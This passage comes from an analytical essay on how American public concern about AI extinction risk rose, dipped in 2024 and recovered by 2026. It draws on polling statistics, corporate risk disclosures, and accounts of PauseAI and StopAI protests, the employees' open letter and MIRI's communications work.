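Two indirect measures do cover 2024, and they point in opposite directions. One is the slight drop in press requests to MIRI that Howe recalled. Journalists who call MIRI almost certainly want to talk about extinction, so the measure is specific, but it is also narrow. Demand in 2023 was mainly for Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and some of the decline may mean only that editors had already interviewed him. Other media were still interested, though. He appeared on PBS News Hour in August 2024, and documentary makers were consulting MIRI's staff.

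The other measure comes from *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), which used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4.8 percent in 2022 to 9.8 percent in 2023, 30.4 percent in 2024 and 41.2 percent in 2025. On its face, concern tripled in 2024, the same year journalists were calling MIRI less.

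Delay is part of the explanation, since press requests come within days of an event and company reports take longer. Most of the reports published in 2023 covered financial years that had ended in 2022, before or just after ChatGPT appeared. The 2024 reports were the first full set written after its release, so the jump that year is largely a late response to the events of 2023.

The two measures also concern different dangers. British law requires the companies' strategic reports to describe the main risks they face, and boards tend to think of risks to the business. In 2025 the most common were competition (27.4 percent of all reports), cybersecurity (25.7 percent), and technical or operational failure (24.2 percent). Jaworski and Sutton used ten categories, none of which was catastrophic risk. That could have hidden some mentions of it, but they also had the model create its own labels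 for 100 risk passages, and every theme that emerged fitted the existing ten. A hundred passages could miss a rare mention of extinction, but the result makes it unlikely that many companies were warning shareholders about it.

Most of the warnings lacked detail. Jaworski and Sutton rated the risk disclosure in only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports as substantive, meaning that it described how the harm would occur and what the company was doing about it. That is about one in ten of the reports that mentioned AI risk. A typical vague warning would be that AI is developing quickly and may affect the business. Companies can add such a sentence because their competitors have, and leave it there for years. Newspapers could therefore have reduced their coverage of extinction risk in the same months that companies were adding a paragraph about AI-written phishing emails.

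## What repeated polls show

Unlike the published counts of news coverage, polls allow a comparison between 2023 and 2024 on catastrophic risk in particular. Repeated questions about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, but two American series are specific enough to use. Prompted concern about extinction fell during 2024 and then recovered. Surveys of unprompted awareness show no fall, but they are so small and far apart in time that they could easily have missed one.

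### YouGov's question about extinction

The polling company YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first put the question to a very large sample in early April, less than two weeks after the pause letter, and repeated it in November. It asked again in March 2024, at the end of 2024, in March and June 2025, and in spring 2026.

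| Poll | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Prompted concern fell ten points in twenty months, a drop of more than a fifth. By spring 2026 it had returned to its starting level.

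The 2023 polls covered all US adults and the later ones covered only adult citizens, but that change probably didn't cause the fall. A few days after the first poll, critics complained that it had primed people, since an earlier question quoted the pause letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second version with 1,000 adult citizens. This version moved the pause question to the end, asked about the end of humanity in general before mentioning AI, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people say that AI could not possibly cause extinction. The result was again 46 percent.

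In the same test, YouGov gave about a third of the second sample the original question about a six-month pause, word for word. Support was 61 percent, compared with 69 percent in the first poll about a week earlier. Answers to identically worded questions may therefore not be comparable, because the questions that come before can also affect them. The extinction question was the third of three in April 2023, but in spring 2026 it was the last of 30 published questions, after a long list of AI's possible harms. The 2023 test suggests that order has little effect on this question, but nobody has repeated that test since.

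### Are the changes larger than chance?

Two polls of the same population will differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind. The usual test divides the change by the size of difference that sampling alone would typically produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two polls, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and p is the share in both polls combined. If opinion had not changed, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty.

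For the fall from 43 percent in November 2023 to 36 percent in December 2024:

p = (0.43 × 1,989 + 0.36 × 1,110) / 3,099 = 0.405

z = −0.07 / √(0.405 × 0.595 × (1/1,989 + 1/1,110)) = −0.07 / 0.0184 = −3.8

For the rise from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June 2025:

p = (0.37 × 1,132 + 0.43 × 1,112) / 2,244 = 0.400

z = 0.06 / √(0.400 × 0.600 × (1/1,132 + 1/1,112)) = 0.06 / 0.0207 = 2.9

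Both results are too large to attribute to chance, but the formula overstates their statistical significance. Pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more than others so that the total resembles the population, which makes a poll less precise than its size suggests. A simple random sample of 1,099 people has a margin of error of 3.0 points. YouGov reports 3.8 points for its 2026 poll, about 1.29 times as much. If the other polls used similar weights, every z should be divided by that factor.

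| Comparison | Change in points | z | z after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | −3 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | −4 | −2.1 | −1.7 |
| March to December 2024 | −3 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| November 2023 to December 2024 | −7 | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| March to June 2025 | +6 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| June 2025 to spring 2026 | +2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| December 2024 to spring 2026 | +9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

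The decline was gradual. Neither step in 2024 is statistically significant alone after accounting for the weighting, but the two combined are. The jump in the spring of 2025 would be weak evidence by itself, since testing seven comparisons can produce a significant result by chance, but the 2026 poll supports it. These tests also assume random samples, and YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of volunteers. If the kind of person who volunteers changed between 2023 and 2025, no statistical test would detect it.

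After the 2024 election, YouGov also began weighting responses by how people had voted that November. This is unlikely to explain much, because liberals and conservatives gave nearly the same answers to the extinction question in 2023, so changing the balance between them would barely have changed the total.

### Did people become less afraid, or less sure?

Some of the early decline in concern reflected growing uncertainty. The share of people who chose neither "concerned" nor "not concerned" rose from 11 percent in November 2023 to about 17 percent in March 2024. Among people who gave an opinion, the concerned share slipped from 48 to 47 percent over the same period. It then fell to 43 percent by March 2025 and stood at 54 percent in spring 2026, about the same as in April 2023. High uncertainty is normal for this subject. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, which publishes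 interviews and career advice, that the share answering "not sure" reaches the high teens or low twenties in percentage terms on some AI questions.

The end-of-2024 poll needs particular care because its respondents were unusually relaxed about AI in general. Only 34 percent expected AI's effects on society to be negative, down from 42 percent in March. Among people in work, YouGov found that 28 percent worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 34 or 35 percent in July 2023, March 2024, August 2024 and June 2025. Americans may have briefly become less worried that winter, or the poll may have happened to reach less worried people.

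The dip in concern about extinction does not depend on that poll. For a few months, people again grew more pessimistic about AI without becoming more afraid of extinction. By March 2025, 40 percent expected negative effects on society, but only 37 percent were concerned about extinction. The drop in that concern from November 2023 to March 2025 has a z of −3.3, or −2.6 after weighting.

The later rise in concern was spread across several AI risks. Between March and June 2025, the share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent. The shares who were very concerned about dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings also rose by five points each. Concern about extinction rose by six points, but on a looser measure that includes people who were "somewhat concerned". Advocates who claim credit for that gain would have to explain why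 worries about deepfakes and loneliness grew about as quickly.

### What people name without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise awareness of such risks, asks people an open question in which they list three events, the most probable first, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". An answer such as "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as awareness, but "technology" does not. Each survey recruits 300 adults living in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the full series.

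| Survey | Named AI | z, compared with the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 2.8 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 2.7 |

With equal samples of 300, the last three tests work out as follows:

12% to 15%: z = 0.03 / √(0.135 × 0.865 × 2/300) = 0.03 / 0.0279 = 1.1

15% to 24%: z = 0.09 / √(0.195 × 0.805 × 2/300) = 0.09 / 0.0324 = 2.8

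24% to 34%: z = 0.10 / √(0.290 × 0.710 × 2/300) = 0.10 / 0.0371 = 2.7

Otto, who reported the December 2025 result for the Observatory, concluded that awareness was "robustly rising". That is correct for the whole series but not established for the first year after the peak, the period that matters most for judging the 2024 campaigns. The change between April 2023 and April 2024 could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 8.5. YouGov's measure fell by 15 percent of its value over almost the same months. The same proportional fall would have taken unprompted awareness from 12 to about 10 percent, a change within that range.

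The Observatory ran no survey between April 2024 and December 2025, so its polls would have missed a fall in awareness over the rest of 2024 if awareness recovered in 2025. Campaigners therefore can't cite these polls as proof that public attention lasted through the dip.

The level is also probably too high for the country as a whole. In August 2025 YouGov showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of extinction and asked them to choose up to three of the most likely. 16 percent picked robots or AI. Four months later, 24 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list. A list normally makes an answer easier to give, so one would expect YouGov's figure to be the higher one. Awareness may have grown in those four months, and YouGov's respondents could choose fewer than three causes. But the Observatory's participants earn money by completing online studies, and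 such people probably also hear more about AI than most Americans do. The Observatory calls its method rough, says that some participants don't take every question seriously, and puts little weight on the 34 percent alone, though its headline is less careful.

The trend can be informative even if the measured level of awareness is wrong, as long as the mix of people on Prolific has stayed about the same. Unprompted awareness more than doubled between April 2024 and summer 2026. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and heavy coverage of rogue systems caused the latest jump, but it did not ask respondents where they had heard of the risk.

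### Why the two series can disagree

In spring 2023, 46 percent of YouGov's respondents said they were concerned, while only 12 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI unprompted. Most of the people who were concerned that spring therefore might not have thought of AI unless a pollster mentioned it.

Naming a cause seems to increase concern. In the second poll of April 2023, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, and 46 percent about AI ending it. The second figure should not be higher, because anyone who fears extinction by AI also fears extinction. YouGov attributed the difference to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general category it belongs to. Two later polls showed a similar gap. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent worried that "a technology" would end humanity, and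 a few weeks or months later, 45 percent worried that AI would.

Awareness of a risk can grow while concern about it shrinks, because people who have heard a warning several times may remember it better but fear it less. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in December 2022 to 33 percent in 2023, 40 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. It was 48 percent in February 2026, after Pew had shortened the question. But the question covers AI of every kind, including homework help and stock prices, not just catastrophic risk.

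The polls give only mixed support to Axios's suggestion in May 2024 that people calmed down because they had got used to chatbots. If familiarity alone were reassuring, the people most familiar with AI should not have been the most worried, but they were. In April 2023, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, against 37 percent of those who never used them. In December 2024, when concern was lowest, it was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36 percent overall. Age explains part of this pattern, since adults under 30 use AI more and were twice as likely as those over 65 to fear extinction from it.

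### Polls that seem to contradict the dip

The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) reports that about 40 percent worried at least "a fair amount" in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, more than in April and June 2023. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, the figure was 44 percent, a rise it called marginal.

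These results and YouGov's can both be right. Rethink Priorities asked about bad effects of any kind, which would include voice cloning or job loss. YouGov's own general question at first moved in the same direction. In June 2023, 35 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and in March 2024, when the wording was slightly different, 42 percent expected its effects to be negative. Over those months, general worry about AI rose while worry about extinction fell. Timing also matters, because Rethink Priorities surveyed people before and after, but not during, November and December 2024, when YouGov found the public least worried.

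Gallup (2026) has repeatedly asked whether AI does more harm than good. The share of adults under 30 who said it does was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. The slight drop in 2024 resembles YouGov's, but a three-point change in one age group could easily be chance. The 20-point rise over the next two years is much less likely to be. Because the question covers harm in general, the rise is better evidence that young people turned against AI than that they feared a catastrophe.

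A forum post cites a much larger fall in concern about losing control of AI, from 67 to 36 percent. The figures are attributed to the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to care about responsible AI. Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) does draw on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. But no two Seismic questions with matching wording have been found that produced these figures, and the figures should not be treated as a trend until such questions are found.

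There are good reasons to doubt that the questions match. A loss of 31 points would be three times YouGov's entire decline. Seismic said in July 2025 that concern about AI was "on the edge of breaking through to the mainstream", which would be an odd thing to say if concern had just halved. A change of format could produce such a gap even if opinion stayed the same. In June 2025, 43 percent of YouGov's respondents said they were concerned about extinction by AI. Seven weeks later, only 16 percent of a similar sample picked AI from the list of likely causes. Charting those two figures as a trend would wrongly suggest that concern had collapsed.

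### The split between liberals and conservatives

Much of the later rise came from liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent.

A 19-point change is large even for a subgroup. If each poll had included only 300 liberals, z would be about 4.7, or 3.6 after weighting. Unless moderates became considerably less worried, total concern must also have been higher in September 2026 than in 2023. That spring, it had only matched the 2023 level. Two polls three years apart would not show whether conservatives' concern fell in 2024 and then recovered, as national concern did.

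The partisan split seems to be recent. On the August 2025 list, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. That comparison exaggerates Republican concern, because respondents could choose only three causes and 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. Still, it doesn't suggest that Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans. By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

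This pattern makes it less likely that a general warning caused the revival, since a message that spread evenly through the population should have moved conservatives at least a little. The pattern fits better with a campaign that reached mainly liberals, or with people taking cues from politicians they trust. We can't tell from the polls which of these explanations is right, because no pollster asked respondents which messages they had seen.

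### How much the issue matters to people

Salience is a stricter measure than concern. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters expected human extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue, and only about 2 percent did both. Roughly two thirds of the voters who put AI near the top therefore had reasons other than extinction, presumably concerns about jobs, data centres or children.

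Voters could choose only two issues, and others competed with AI risk for those places, as in the polls Mueller described, so it would be too harsh to conclude that voters don't care. But elected officials pay attention to how issues rank, and they have little reason to act on a risk that 27 percent of voters expect and 2 percent vote on. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with The Argument's editors, worried that only a crisis would change the ranking. Lakshya Jain, the outlet's political data director, thought opinion could move quickly once the danger stopped being theoretical.

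No comparable poll from 2023 or 2024 measured AI's importance as a voting issue, so it is unknown whether that importance rose or fell during the dip. The earlier ranking of dangers is only a rough substitute. In April 2023, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction by level of concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). It ranked fifth again in August 2025, but the list and the question were different.

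### The level in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

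Quinnipiac's 73 percent is not directly comparable with YouGov's spring figure of 45 percent, because the questions differ. Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten survival, while YouGov asks whether it *will* end the human race, which takes much more pessimism to worry about. Almost everyone in Quinnipiac's poll also gave a definite answer, whereas 18 percent of YouGov's respondents were not sure. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure to 54 percent, which closes about a third of the 28-point gap. Some of the rest may be a real increase over the summer, but the difference in wording makes it impossible to tell how much.

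Quinnipiac asked one question in both March and September. The share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little, and was 53 percent in September. Over that summer, rogue systems were in the news, and unprompted awareness of extinction risk among the Observatory's participants was higher than it had ever been. This is at least a hint that the newer worry was about something more specific than everyday annoyances.

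The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly recruited panel in the last week of September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. However, it is easy to agree that humans should stay in charge of machines, even without having heard any argument about extinction.

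People also differed over which danger worried them more. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Both can be catastrophic risks, but some of the 52 percent were probably thinking of propaganda and fraud, which "harm to humanity" could include.

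## Protests, open letters and calls for a halt

When pollsters asked about extinction, concern drifted down between March and December 2024. In the same months, activists protested in several countries, blocked OpenAI's doors and signed an open letter. Most of these outside campaigns were too small to change national poll results whatever their message, so the decline doesn't show that they failed.

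### PauseAI and StopAI

PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Fortune). Its main action of 2024 came on Monday 13 May, a week before the Seoul summit. Protesters in 13 countries, including the United States, Brazil, Germany and Australia, wanted governments to freeze work on new cutting-edge models until companies agreed to thorough safety tests (Gordon, 2024, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, TIME). The protests took place in 14 cities, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024).

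About 20 people protested in London outside the government's science and technology department. A Wired reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, watched them work out their chants on the spot, with one person suggesting "Later?" as the answer to "When do we want it?" If every city drew as many people as London, which is a guess, about 280 people protested worldwide.

As PauseAI had predicted, a protest by 20 people on a side street got good coverage for its size, with reports in TIME and Wired. PauseAI also keeps a list of press coverage, which includes a Bloomberg report on its February 2024 protest at OpenAI. But the list doesn't show how many people read the reports, or whether editors would otherwise have run another story about AI's dangers that week.

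The polls couldn't have detected an effect of this size. After allowing for weighting, two YouGov polls of 1,100 people each can't reliably distinguish a change of less than about five points from chance, and five points is 13 million of the country's roughly 260 million adults. The protests also fell in the same month as the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, so even a large jump in concern would have had several possible causes. A local test would have been more sensitive, such as comparing newspaper coverage in the 14 cities with coverage in similar cities that had no protest, but no such comparison has turned up.

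The protests were more specific. PauseAI (2024) told potential marchers that AI might destroy humanity, and Gordon's article explained that argument at some length, along with the objections of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Some protesters had other grievances too. One speaker accused AI companies of mistreating workers and stealing other people's work. A freelance writer said that ChatGPT had reduced demand for her writing, though she mainly feared that future systems would be more dangerous. The February protest was less clearly about catastrophe. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, its main demand was that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon, after the company had removed a ban on military use from its policies.

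Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started StopAI in 2024 after a split in PauseAI. They wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." StopAI announced a sit-in at OpenAI's gate for 21 October. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post by one of the organisers, laid out the plan. Activists would block the gate, accept arrest, and return until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm.

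The blockades continued into 2025. Reichstadter said they had "gotten attention around the world", according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reported only about 35 protesters on Saturday, 22 February 2025, when members chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters. The offices were closed that day. Many of the protesters had also come to demand a federal investigation into the death of Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of violating copyright, so reporters could focus on that demand instead of the blockade.

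The blockades did lead to coverage later. In November 2025 a member of StopAI's defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage with a well-known basketball coach, which made national headlines. In 2026 a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, over the February sit-in (San Francisco District Attorney, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, 2026). Democracy Now! introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. But this coverage came more than a year after the blockades, when AI was already a much bigger story, so it did not help during the dip.

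ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, two larger groups, are harder to judge because no account of how many people either reached in 2024 has turned up. ControlAI, the group behind the "Narrow Path" plan, campaigned in public and briefed lawmakers, while the Future of Life Institute continued its public warnings. The institute also works through other groups. By 2026 it was PauseAI's largest single funder, and PauseAI had taken its name from the institute's 2023 letter. Counting the two as independent campaigns would overstate how broad the movement was.

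### When employees spoke out

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). Four of the OpenAI signatories were still at the company and withheld their names. Newsio's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's serious risk* (2024) lists the letter's four demands: an end to agreements that forbid criticism, an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after internal channels fail.

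The letter had thirteen signatures, but it was at least as prominent as the May protests, which took place in thirteen countries. The New York Times covered it the same day, and the Guardian report *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* (Robins-Early) called it one of the most public statements about AI's dangers from inside a secretive industry. It also drew a response in Congress, where Warren and Trahan (2024) cited both the employees' letter and the Times report in *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*. The protests are not known to have produced anything similar. The letter seems to have drawn more attention, but nobody has counted the articles about either, so it is uncertain how much more.

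The most likely reason is that the employees had new information. Someone who has worked at OpenAI can describe what its managers did, rather than repeating Geoffrey Hinton's views as a protester might. Lawmakers also had a specific wrong to pursue, because OpenAI's contracts had threatened departing staff with losing their vested equity if they criticised the company.

That same advantage made the coverage less specific, and a reader could have understood the whole affair as a dispute about employment law. The letter mentioned "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction", but at the end of a list that began with inequality and misinformation. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* put extinction in its headline, but Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) introduced the story with concerns about "accuracy, safety and fairness".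 Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) compared the signatories to earlier critics at Meta and Google, whose complaints were not about extinction. When Warren and Trahan described the letter, they went straight on to the contracts.

The letter also came after the May resignations and the revelations about the contracts, so some of its coverage was due to OpenAI's own conduct. Advocates can help employees who want to speak by providing lawyers or introductions to reporters, but they can't control when a scandal happens.

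### Do radical protests hurt moderate groups?

PauseAI forbids law-breaking, and Elmore told Goldman that it vets volunteers and controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can sometimes help moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals. The effect can be positive, if moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the whole movement looks unreasonable. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes Haines's study of donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, which supported the positive version.

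Experimental results are mixed. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on the climate. Adding a faction that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, raised support for a moderate faction, but adding one with radical demands did not.

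Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and identified with it more. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, the team's own summary, gives p-values of 0.004 and 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such results. A p-value doesn't show how large an effect is, but dividing the matching z by the square root of the sample size gives a rough correlation:

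support: r ≈ 2.88 / √1,415 = 0.08

identification: r ≈ 2.70 / √1,415 = 0.07

These are small on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The conversion assumes a simple test on the whole sample, so it gives only the order of magnitude. The cause is also uncertain, because the COP27 climate summit took place at about the same time. People who followed the news closely that month would have heard more about both groups.

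Other experiments found no such benefit. In the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, participants read about protests, the most extreme of which damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax. Support for a moderate climate group did not increase. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not measurably against the cause. Joly found much the same in a survey experiment on protests that block roads and buildings.

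The study could have missed a small effect on support for the cause. If half of the 511 people read about each kind of protest, it would usually detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation but often miss a smaller one. The experiments consistently found that people dislike disruptive protesters, but they don't rule out that a little of that dislike spreads to the cause. In *Do Words Matter*, Testori (2026) still calls the effectiveness of such tactics uncertain.

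None of these experiments concerned AI. The closest work on AI, *Go Mobilize*, is a historical comparison of the first protests for a pause with those against genetically modified crops. It concludes that a pause will be hard to win in the short run because the protesters lack political allies.

There are two reasons to doubt that any radical flank effect, good or bad, occurred in 2024. Unlike the famous Just Stop Oil, StopAI was a few dozen people in one city, and most of the public can't have compared PauseAI with a group they had never heard of. The experiments also measured support for a group or policy, not whether people thought about a risk at all. On that question, Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises that protests which look legitimate are more likely to produce coverage of the issue than of the conflict. StopAI's arrests risked drawing coverage to the conflict instead,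 though FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three of them and still put "human extinction" in its first sentence.

### MIRI's plan and what came of it

MIRI published both a plan for 2024 and a frank account of how it went, so its output is easier to check than any other group's. In its mission update early that year, MIRI (2024) explained why it had turned from research to persuasion. Its leaders no longer expected technical work to succeed in time, and the public's response in 2023 had surprised them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their probability of doomsday. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that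 technical research written for government advisers would do more good than philosophical arguments for the public.

The communications strategy that MIRI published in May divided its output into "rock" and "wave". Rock is material that stays useful for years, such as a website or a book. Wave is a quick response to the news, such as an interview or a social media post. Each was meant to lead people to the other. Someone hears about the risk on a talk show, looks it up and finds MIRI's website, then follows MIRI on social media and keeps seeing reminders. In Downs's terms, MIRI was trying to prevent the boredom of the fourth stage. MIRI decided to start with rock so that people who looked it up after an interview would find something good.

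Very little of it appeared in 2024, which Howe called "a year for building capacity and finding our footing". Howe recalled that the communications team began the year with two people and hired three more, one in February and two in late April. The new website missed its planned launch dates and appeared quietly after the year had ended. The team had trouble with web developers and changed strategy midway, but the writing was the biggest problem. MIRI's senior staff knew how technical readers misunderstand the argument, while the new writers had experience teaching ordinary audiences, and each side often doubted the other's approach. By spring, Gretta Duleba had decided that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing. She stepped back from managing the team towards the end of the year.

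MIRI lacked people who could write to its standards, not money. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million across all its work, less than it had expected, and reserves of $16 million. According to Howe's *Communications in Hard Mode*, its standards rule out euphemisms, arguments the writers think are weak, and compromise demands offered as a step towards the real one. Howe admitted that MIRI wasn't "shipping enough yet".

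MIRI's experience in 2024 therefore can't show that a blunt message about extinction fails, because the message reached hardly anyone new. It is better evidence that the approach is hard to carry out, since an organisation with ample money, a clear goal and a famous spokesman spent a year on the foundations. Putting rock material first also had a drawback. The OpenAI resignations and the employees' letter were the moments for wave material, which the team was still learning to produce. Howe seems to have agreed, because he promised that in 2025 MIRI would err towards publishing before it was fully satisfied.

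Under Kingdon's theory, 2024 can be seen more favourably, as preparation for a policy window that had not yet opened. MIRI was already working on the book it published in 2025. But that defence can only be judged by what happened in 2025, and it gives no reason to think that MIRI kept the risk visible during the dip.

### Did alarm discredit the cause?

Some people who share the activists' worries think extreme claims did damage. StopAI's press release for the October sit-in put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI above 99 percent. A commenter on the organiser's post said that readers would check what experts believed, find that only a fringe agreed, and dismiss the group as cranks. The organiser accepted much of this criticism. Another commenter pointed out that Extinction Rebellion had succeeded in Britain while making claims that went beyond the science. That is a fair reply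 about gaining fame, but climate activists could rely on a broad scientific consensus about the underlying problem, which StopAI lacked.

MIRI faced a milder version of the complaint. A commenter on Howe's post argued that a 50 percent chance of everyone dying should be alarming enough, and that claiming near-certainty invites mockery. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that MIRI gives its own view and has never claimed to speak for all experts. The commenter later conceded that some people would hear "50 percent" and decide to take the risk.

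After a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence and that he had never been a member. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. The attack may well have harmed the movement's reputation, but it came too late to explain the dip in 2024.

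The timing also counts against the milder objections. YouGov's measure of concern fell ten points, seven of them by March 2024, before the May protests, MIRI's communications strategy and StopAI's first blockade. If alarm put people off, most of the damage must have come from the alarm of 2023, when industry leaders themselves signed the best-known warning.

Defenders of plain speech reply that nobody has properly tried it. Duleba thought there was a "void at the candid end" of the debate. She was largely right about 2024, when MIRI did little to fill that void. The reply is weaker for 2023, because Yudkowsky's TIME article was as blunt as anything MIRI has planned since and reached a large audience, yet concern still fell over the following year. Defenders could correctly say that one burst of attention is different from the steady reminders MIRI had in mind. Nobody delivered those reminders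 in 2024 on a scale that a poll could have picked up.

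## Briefing lawmakers and officials in private

A lobbyist in Washington tries to reach the few hundred aides and officials who handle technology policy, a much smaller audience than a protester's. So groups too small to move public opinion in 2024 might still have kept the people who write laws worried about catastrophic risk.

### How inside lobbying works

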